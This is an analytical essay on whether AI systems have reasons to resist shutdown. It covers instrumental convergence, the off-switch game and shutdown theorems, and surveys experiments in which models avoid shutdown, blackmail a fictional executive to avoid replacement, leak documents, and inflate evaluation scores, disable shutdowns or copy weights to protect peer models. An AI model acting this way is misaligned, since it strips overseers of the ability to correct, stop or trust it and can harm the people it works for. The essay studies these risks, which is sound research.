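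To do either, the AI needs some way of affecting the world. A computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no one reading its screen, will stop when somebody cuts the power, whatever it has worked out. Russell's comparison with AlphaGo leaves this out. Nobody is likely to beat AlphaGo at Go, but anyone in the server room can stop it by pulling out the cable, which is what the objector has in mind. The comparison works only if the AI can respond to an attempt to unplug it, as AlphaGo responds to an opponent's move.

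The objectors are right that an isolated machine is easy to unplug, but companies are mostly building other kinds. Few people would pay for a machine that can't do anything and whose output nobody reads. Once people use a machine's answers, it has a channel to them, and an agent that runs code has many more channels. Isolation can also fail, as it did with the OpenAI model that started in a closed environment and then broke into Hugging Face.

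Another problem is that "too clever" can explain any behaviour. People who give this answer can call an AI dangerous if it misbehaves and deceptive if it behaves well. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that a system is concealing hostile aims, and then watches it behave well for a year. If a hostile system would certainly have behaved well too, the odds are still 1 to 4. If a hostile system would have had an even chance of giving itself away, the odds fall to 1 to 8. Someone who insists that concealment would be perfect therefore can't treat good behaviour as evidence either way.

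Defenders can avoid this by assuming that concealment improves gradually. In that case, weaker systems should get caught trying to deceive people or escape before stronger ones succeed. Years of capable systems making no such attempts would be a reason to worry less. The incidents described on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, in which AI systems planned to steal their own weights, are at least the kind of evidence that might not have turned up.

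### Predicting the winner without the moves

Objectors often ask how the AI would stop someone from pulling the plug. Defenders answer that they don't need to know. Hinton said there were so many ways for a superintelligence to get rid of people that it was "not worth speculating about" them, and Yudkowsky told readers who wanted his method to "learn to respect the unknown unknowns". Hinton also pointed out that people will never again play chess as well as programs do. A spectator can be sure that a top program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the program.

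This is a good answer to the demand for a detailed scenario, and the lack of one isn't evidence that the worry is wrong. But the spectator's confidence comes from many earlier games in which both players wanted to win and started with the same pieces. If the program has only its king, and the amateur has a king, a queen and a rook, an amateur who knows the basic checkmates will win, even though the program is the better player.

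The operator of an isolated machine has a large advantage over the AI. A company gives much of that advantage away when its AI writes its software, runs its servers and advises its managers, which makes Russell's prediction that the AI will have "taken steps" to prevent a shutdown much more plausible. The prediction also depends on the AI wanting something that a shutdown would prevent, and having had time to act before anyone became suspicious. If all these conditions hold, not knowing the AI's plan is little reason to think the off switch would work.

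Nobody has seen a superintelligence face people with an off switch, so nobody can be as confident of the outcome as the chess spectator. Hinton told his interviewer that anyone who claims to know just what will happen is "talking nonsense", and that his own estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes people out is "just gut". Russell puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, who in his view have failed to explain why a superintelligence would necessarily stay under human control. That is a fair demand on people who want to build one, but those who say it would be too clever to unplug still have to explain what a particular system could do about the switch.

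## Why might an AI have a reason to avoid being switched off?

Russell expects a machine to resist being switched off because it can't meet its objective once it is off. Stephen Omohundro had already made this argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Both relied on the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. People who want very different things mostly want money, because money helps with nearly all of them. Omohundro and Bostrom thought staying switched on would be useful to machines in the same way.

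### The robot and the coffee

Russell sums up the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only aim is to bring its owner coffee, and it succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interferes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Disabling its off switch before setting out raises that to 95 per cent. A robot that always picks the most reliable way to get the coffee will therefore disable the switch, even if nobody has given it a survival instinct.

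These figures assume that disabling the switch always works and has no drawbacks. Suppose instead that the owner switches the robot off at once if the attempt fails. The robot already has a nine-in-ten chance of being left alone, so trying is worthwhile only if the attempt works more than nine times in ten. In general, the robot gains from interfering only if the risk of failure is smaller than the risk of shutdown it already faces. It therefore has little reason to try when its owner watches closely and seldom uses the switch, but a strong reason when the owner has just announced a shutdown.

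### Does it hold for almost any goal?

Bostrom held that self-preservation raises an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue it. His list of such instrumental goals also included keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize Omohundro as holding that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would have such incentives by default.

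Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the claim some mathematical support. They modelled an agent that moves step by step between states of the world and collects rewards along the way. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that only a rather particular set of rewards makes that state the best place to spend the rest of time, so most sets of rewards favour staying on. But an agent may avoid its off switch without seeing any need to overpower humanity, and the same paper finds that Turner and colleagues offered little argument for their conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

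The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubted even the first step. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia. Because people know nothing about her desires in this scenario, he treated them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then used decision theory to work out which choices she would be more likely to make than if she picked at random. With four options, for example, a chance above one in four counts as a bias, even if she will probably choose something else. He found that Sia would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and making choices that give her more choices later. He found no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. In his view the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

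Gallow also distinguished between what would be useful and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with most of his aims, he wrote, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. The coffee robot's bungled attempt illustrates the same point. Some people had told him that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. He answered that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there are few is already guessing at the agent's desires.

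Gallow's result doesn't apply to the coffee robot, because nobody drew its aim at random. He said it was fair to think that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing, but he set the point aside. It matters a lot here, because companies train AI systems to get things done, and a system that isn't running gets nothing done. In one of his examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, because pursuing them would only delay the milk. But she can't deliver the milk if somebody switches her off in the car park, so she has a reason to stay on until it arrives, although stopping to disable the switch would delay the milk too.

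*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow that if a goal takes time to reach, an early shutdown sets it back by definition, whatever randomly chosen agents would want. The paper concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. Relatedly, Nathaniel Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The coffee example uses the simplest account, on which anything that makes success more likely promotes the goal. Even a one-in-a-million gain then counts, so knowing that an agent has a reason tells us little about what it will do.

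### Cars without brakes

In 2019 LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, which started an exchange with Russell. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with that goal. Russell added a harsher version of the coffee story. If a human has any chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human, then pressing the button is part of the best way to get the coffee. He wrote that this involves "no hatred, no desire for power" and called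 it "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun made five replies. Three of them concern the robot's motive:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on, and people can turn it off.
- Its designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
- They would have to be incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms to the objective when the machine behaves badly.

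His other two replies were about whether a machine could be defeated. He wrote that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person who is infinitely more intelligent than it is. He also wrote that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power.

The first reply is correct about coffee, but it doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market trader, whose task never ends. Many of the jobs companies would like to give AI agents also have no end point. The reply also doesn't help an owner who wants to stop the robot halfway through the errand, perhaps because it is about to scald somebody.

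Most of the argument was about the second reply. LeCun compared Russell's worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that choose posts to get the most clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had to change it later.

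The Facebook example supports both Russell and LeCun. The company made the mistake Russell described and then corrected it in the way LeCun said companies would. The correction was possible because engineers could change the objective whenever they decided to, and nothing in LeCun's account suggests that the software interfered. He and Russell disagreed about whether engineers could still do this with a far more capable system. Gallow's findings help Russell's case here, because one of the three biases Gallow confirmed was towards keeping one's desires as they are. An agent with that bias has a reason to prevent the kind of correction that LeCun's third reply depends on.

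Zador objected to the button that switches off the human. He argued that killing people is risky for the robot because others will retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could do just as well by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He was probably right that killing someone is seldom the best way to fetch coffee. But nobody could turn off a robot with a force field around its switch, and Russell pointed out that this is one of the things he wants to avoid.

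LeCun also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". This reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now that companies sell AI agents. It still raises the question of whether a trained system pursues a goal, as Russell assumes in his arithmetic, or has only learned behaviour that scored well in training.

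Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested in summarising the dispute that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people can fix badly chosen objectives, while Russell was not, given the stakes. Neither side had offered a way to estimate that chance.

### The off-switch game

Russell's own proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He and three colleagues at Berkeley had already worked out a simple model of what would happen to the off switch if people did so (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *The Off-Switch Game*). In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off,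 which is worth zero.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to an action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −20. The human knows the true value.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a human who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 8 − 12e |

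Asking the faultless human is worth 4 more than acting without asking, because she prevents the bad outcome, a loss of 20 that would happen one time in five. The robot therefore leaves its switch alone, since its only goal is to benefit the human. For the coffee robot, the switch is only something that might interrupt its errand, whereas in the off-switch game, a human reaching for the switch gives the robot information about whether its plan was good.

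Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They also proved that a robot certain of the action's value has no incentive to ask. If the human makes a mistake with probability e, a robot that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from asking, so it will bypass her whenever e is above zero.

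An uncertain robot will still defer to a human who makes some mistakes. In the table, a human error rate of e reduces the value of asking by 8e for good actions the human blocks and 4e for bad actions the human allows, to 8 − 12e. When e exceeds one third, this falls below 4, the value of acting at once, and the robot bypasses the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes the right result. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

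The limit of one third depends on the numbers in this example. Call the expected gain from the action G (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected harm H (here 0.2 × 20 = 4). If G is larger than H, the robot asks as long as the human's error rate is below H ÷ (G + H). The robot therefore tolerates more human error when it believes it could do more harm. If it thought the chance of the bad outcome was 1 per cent instead of 20, the limit would fall from one third to about 2 per cent.

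People are usually more careful when a lot is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled not only a human with a fixed error rate but also one whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to ask equals the variance of the estimate multiplied by how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's true value, minus the size of the average estimate multiplied by the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot asks when it is unsure and she is a good judge, and stops asking when it is confident and she often overrules it.

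Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. In the simulations, a robot less certain than its evidence warranted produced less value for its customers, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The model also covers only one decision and one human, who is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn her wishes elsewhere and then decide for itself.

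Later researchers have mostly extended this result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon had the robot learn a person's preferences from her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. They confirmed that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

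### The hotel booking

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks these results give too little assurance. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob who can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always matches what she wants. But she may misspeak, Rob may mishear her, or she may not be honest with herself about the price. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

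This matches the formula from the table, since Rob's expected gain is 40.5 and his expected harm only 0.5. Neth drew the uncomfortable conclusion that whether Rob asks depends on his starting beliefs about Alice's preferences, which are presumably as hard to get right as a written list of human preferences. The off-switch game had appealed to people because nobody knows how to write a correct list, and a robot that always asks doesn't need one. Neth's more serious example is an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange for ever. The AI might be confident enough to go ahead without asking, even though people would very much want it to ask.

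Rob might also have reasons not to ask Alice that have nothing to do with her reliability. The proof that learning is always worthwhile assumes that an agent maximizes expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs in the mathematically correct way. In general, exact revision takes more computation than any real machine can do, and an agent that knows it might revise wrongly can do better by refusing free information. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case can also do better by refusing, because misleading evidence matters more to it. Even an agent that values information may ask Alice, hear her say no and book the room anyway.

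Neth concluded that assumptions strong enough to prove an AI will defer may not be true of real systems, while weaker assumptions don't prove much. This defeats the claim that uncertainty guarantees an AI will let people switch it off, but uncertainty can still help. A robot that gives serious weight to the harm it might do will still defer to quite fallible people, while one that is confident and wrong about that harm is dangerous.

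### A button nobody interferes with

Another approach is to aim directly at the behaviour people want from a machine with an off switch. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a system that accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their conditions, a corrigible system should:

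1. tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

They then tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would accept being turned off without otherwise behaving differently. The best they could achieve, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. This falls well short of the list above, because an agent that doesn't care about its switch has no reason to repair it.

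Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduced the task to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some systems meet all three requirements easily. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can't interfere with its operators and shows no sign of knowing that they could shut it down, so they can do so whatever goal it appears to pursue. The requirements become difficult to meet when agents know about the button and can affect it.

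Thornley puts such an agent in a situation with three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case there is some chance that a person presses it. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers that chance, or try to cause it, which raises the chance. He assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are consistent, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
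- it would rather have a higher chance of the outcome it prefers;
- it doesn't mind exchanging a chance of one outcome for an equal chance of another that it likes just as much;
- it plans ahead by predicting what it will do at the next step;
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

From these assumptions he proved that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The reasoning is similar to the coffee example. The three options differ only in how likely each outcome is, and the agent cares only about the outcome, so it picks the option that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

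The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but a second theorem suggests that such agents are hard to make useful. A useful agent has to rank many outcomes as better or worse than others, so it will often care whether the button is pressed. According to a third theorem, an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will give up something now to influence the button later, and the more it cares about the future, the more it will give up. A patient coffee robot might skip making coffee this morning to make sure that nobody can stop it tomorrow.

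Thornley presented the theorems as a guide for engineers. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must break at least one of his conditions, so engineers can look for a condition that an agent could break and still be useful. He found no obvious candidate at first, but later proposed that an agent should have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between a short future and a long one, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one.

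Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea this year with small simulated agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. The trained agents chose between short and long games nearly at random and collected nearly as many coins as they could in either. Thorstad objects that this training makes the agents worse at their job. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it and collects both coins. An agent trained by Cullen's method presses it only about half the time, even if the later steps offer a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is justified before someone has shown that the danger is real.

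### Being asked to stop

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most thorough recent case that nobody has shown it would be hard to shut down a capable agent whose actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a reason to avoid shutdown, but he thinks the arguments that shutdown would be hard all need further premises about what the agent values.

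One problem is that the coffee robot has only one goal, while a real agent may have many, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on helps with the coffee, but we can't conclude that it is best for all the agent's goals together without knowing what they are and how much each counts. A second problem is that a catastrophe would ruin most goals. A robot that brings people coffee needs people to drink it. To argue that it would resist shutdown even if doing so caused a catastrophe, one has to assume that it cares little about human welfare or that some other goal outweighs everything lost.

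Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, and that a request to stop may change those preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found on the pavement, but when told to drop it, it prefers to drop it. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, which gives the agent a reason to change its mind about the consequences. An agent that respects people's wishes will also no longer be indifferent to having interfered with the button, which violates Thornley's last assumption.

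Both changes depend on the agent already caring about people's wishes or about the harm they are warning it of. The coffee robot cares about neither. If its owner announces that she will probably switch it off, raising the chance of shutdown from 10 to 90 per cent, the robot's chance of success with the switch working falls from 85.5 to 9.5 per cent. Disabling the switch would then raise its chance of success by 85.5 percentage points, up from 9.5 before the announcement. A warning that would persuade a considerate agent to stop therefore gives the robot a much stronger reason to interfere. Thorstad's and Russell's arguments are both valid, but they reach opposite conclusions because Thorstad and Russell assume different kinds of agent.

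Thornley argued that it could be hard to create agents that always do what people want, because even the engineers who oversee the training have little idea what goes on inside the trained agent. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would carry on towards catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop. He is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't show this, but he hasn't proved his own claim that a well-trained agent will heed the warning, confident as he is in it.

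Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that trained agents might avoid shutdown in new situations. They assumed that training fixes an agent's rewards in the situations it has met, and that all possible rewards elsewhere are equally likely. If one such set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces an equally likely set that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of possible agents that would choose to shut down.

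Thorstad rejects the assumption. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because it is the first one they have seen, and current AI models also carry lessons over to new cases. This seems right, and it badly weakens the argument. He does grant a milder worry, that ordinary training may include too few shutdown requests for an agent to learn how to respond to them.

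Thorstad restricts his argument to existential catastrophe, but the off-switch objection is also a reply to worries about smaller dangers, such as an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Breaking in wouldn't defeat the agent's own goals, so one of Thorstad's two problems doesn't apply. The other still does, because the agent might care about the people telling it to stop.

### How much of the argument is left

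Russell was right on his main point against LeCun, that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without a survival instinct. The coffee arithmetic is enough to prove it. No one has proved the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will resist shutdown. Gallow's results count against that claim, and the off-switch game is a counterexample, since its robot is perfectly rational and prefers to keep its off switch.

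An AI still has an incentive to avoid being switched off if its goals need it to keep running and it gives people's wishes too little weight. It will act on that incentive if it knows about the switch and can interfere without giving up too much else it values. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that the recent criticism changes what defenders of the shutdown concern must show with evidence but doesn't remove that concern.

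Developers have some control over most of these conditions. They can give an agent short tasks with a clear end, keep the switch out of its reach, and watch it closely enough that interfering isn't worth the risk. Commercial pressure works against short tasks, because customers will pay more for an agent that can work for a week. The weight an agent gives to people's wishes is the hardest condition to check. Designers of the off-switch game can set it by assumption, but developers of a language model have to train for it and then test the result. Researchers have begun to run such tests by giving language models a task and letting them discover that a shutdown is coming.

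## Do today's AI systems resist being switched off?

Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They announced it in 2025 and published the full version, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, in 2026. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would shut it down. If it went on to answer later problems, it had got round the shutdown, and the researchers counted this as shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that avoids or hinders a shutdown.

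Thorstad reports that in what he calls the most comprehensive study so far, the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often. The high rates didn't surprise Thorstad, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He was more struck that clear instructions didn't always prevent resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to zero and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of trials. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task only lowered its rate to 67 per cent. An instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered it to 2 per cent.

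### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, rebuilt the experiment at Google DeepMind, mainly with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a run as a failure if the model did anything except shut down at once, even if it only looked around first. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

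| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it shut down at once |
|---|---|
| Only that its next request would shut it down | 7% |
| In advance, that such a message might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| That complying takes precedence over all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

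Rajamanoharan and Nanda explained how to comply because the model had sometimes stopped responding, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Under the clarified instructions, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown, in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million such requests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that more runs might turn up a few.

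The model's written reasoning suggested why it had failed to comply. Whenever it disobeyed after an advance warning, its reasoning cited the need to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 33 per cent of the failures without an advance warning, and 89 per cent of those with one, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and said most players would assume the voice was part of the game.

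Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a will to survive and that they, too, attributed most of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks. But their own version of the priority instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model. They added that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, whereas they had found the resistance in roughly the second set-up they tried. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing, which is compatible with a mild preference for staying on but counts against a strong one.

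By this point the two teams agreed on most of the facts but still disagreed about what a drive to finish tasks implies. One commenter argued that an AI which avoids shutdown because shutdown would spoil its task is doing what the theory of shutdown incentives predicts, and would work out again in each session that staying on is useful. On this view, an explicit instruction can override the reasoning in the one case it forbids, but won't stop the AI from taking some other unwanted step for the same reason. The researcher answered that it matters greatly whether the goal comes from the instructions or from the model itself, because people who can set the goal in plain language can also add that obeying them always comes first. That answer is convincing as long as models give such an instruction the weight people intend, which Grok 4 didn't do until the wording became extreme.

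### Blackmail at a fictional company

Unlike the maths experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers, gave the AI a chance to hurt someone in order to stay on. Each model played Alex, an AI that handles email for a company, Summit Bridge, and has instructions to serve American interests. From the emails, Alex learns that the company is changing direction and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it within hours and install a system with the opposite goals. The emails also reveal that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times per model and counted how often Alex used the affair to blackmail him. It also ran a version in which Alex had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities but performed better.

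| Model | Blackmail rate, threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate, threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
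| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

(People often quote 84 per cent for Claude Opus 4. That figure comes from the system card, the report Anthropic published alongside the model, as Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reported.)

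The results in the right-hand column are hard to explain if models only want to finish their tasks. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing Kyle once it had no goal of its own to defend, but Opus 4 kept blackmailing him nearly as often as before. Anthropic found that the models' written reasoning varied. Some thought they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Some doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, and some made direct statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives and could not say how much of the behaviour came from any real desire to continue.

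Without a threat or a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In another version, Anthropic guaranteed that the model would stay on but gave it a goal that clashed with the company's. Every model still leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, which a wish to avoid shutdown can't explain. Even when told not to use people's private affairs as leverage, Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent.

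Anthropic said the scenario was contrived. Its researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The prompts implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach and that his likely successors agreed with him, so blackmail looked like the only way out. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may expect to use a secret it has just discovered. The rates therefore measure how often models blackmail in a situation designed to produce blackmail. Stronger evidence is that models from other companies often did the same, though nobody had tuned the prompts for them. Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

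In another test, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21 per cent of 500 runs, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of those. It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 65 per cent of runs, and it blackmailed him in 6.5 per cent of those. Anthropic concluded that its main figures might be too low, because a more realistic scenario could produce more misbehaviour. But asking the question also greatly reduced the blackmail rate, which was only about 19 per cent across all the runs in which the model took a view, far below the rates in the table.

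Later work has made the original result look more fragile. A Google DeepMind study from March 2026, described in Kahn's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), traced most earlier findings of this kind to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without such language the risk fell to almost nothing, and the DeepMind team noted that businesses hardly ever write prompts like that. This doesn't fit easily with Opus 4's 86 per cent in a version with no assigned goal. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran Anthropic's scenarios and found that every model refused to leak the documents. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. That seems right, because a developer can train a model to behave well in a published scenario, and its good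 behaviour there is then weak evidence of how it would behave in situations nobody has written down.

### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that AI models sometimes interfere with the shutdown of other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), they asked one AI to assess another, or to manage the server that held the other's weights. If the first AI did its job properly, the second would be shut down. Nobody asked the first AI to prevent this, but all eight models tested sometimes did so, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown, copying the other model's weights to another server, or behaving well only when they believed people were watching.

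According to Kahn, in 99.7 per cent of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent when it had information about another model. In the 2026 Asimov debate, Schmidt expected other AI systems to keep a superintelligence under control. These results are a reason to check whether the controlling systems would report honestly on the ones they control.

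*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication of part of the work with five of the models, confirmed that models favour their peers, and cooperative peers more, but not the size of the effect. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash on its original set-up, so Google may have altered the model. The independent team then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and models protected the human about as much as they had protected AI peers. The result makes loyalty among machines an unlikely explanation and fits better with one Potter and colleagues had listed, that safety training leaves models with too broad an idea of harm. Even under that explanation, a model that distorts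 an assessment to save someone's job is misreporting to the people who rely on it.

### Models in use in autumn 2026

The newest evidence comes from *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, who proved the theorems about shutdown buttons. They inserted a request to stop into records of AI agents at work and looked at what a model did next. The records came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and their AI assistants. With seven models, 50 tasks or conversations from each source, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each record, they collected 63,000 responses.

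A model has reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, because the message might come from an attacker who planted it in a file rather than from the operator. Earlier tests mostly ignored this problem, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature that shows who sent the message. They counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the shutdown or carried on with its work.

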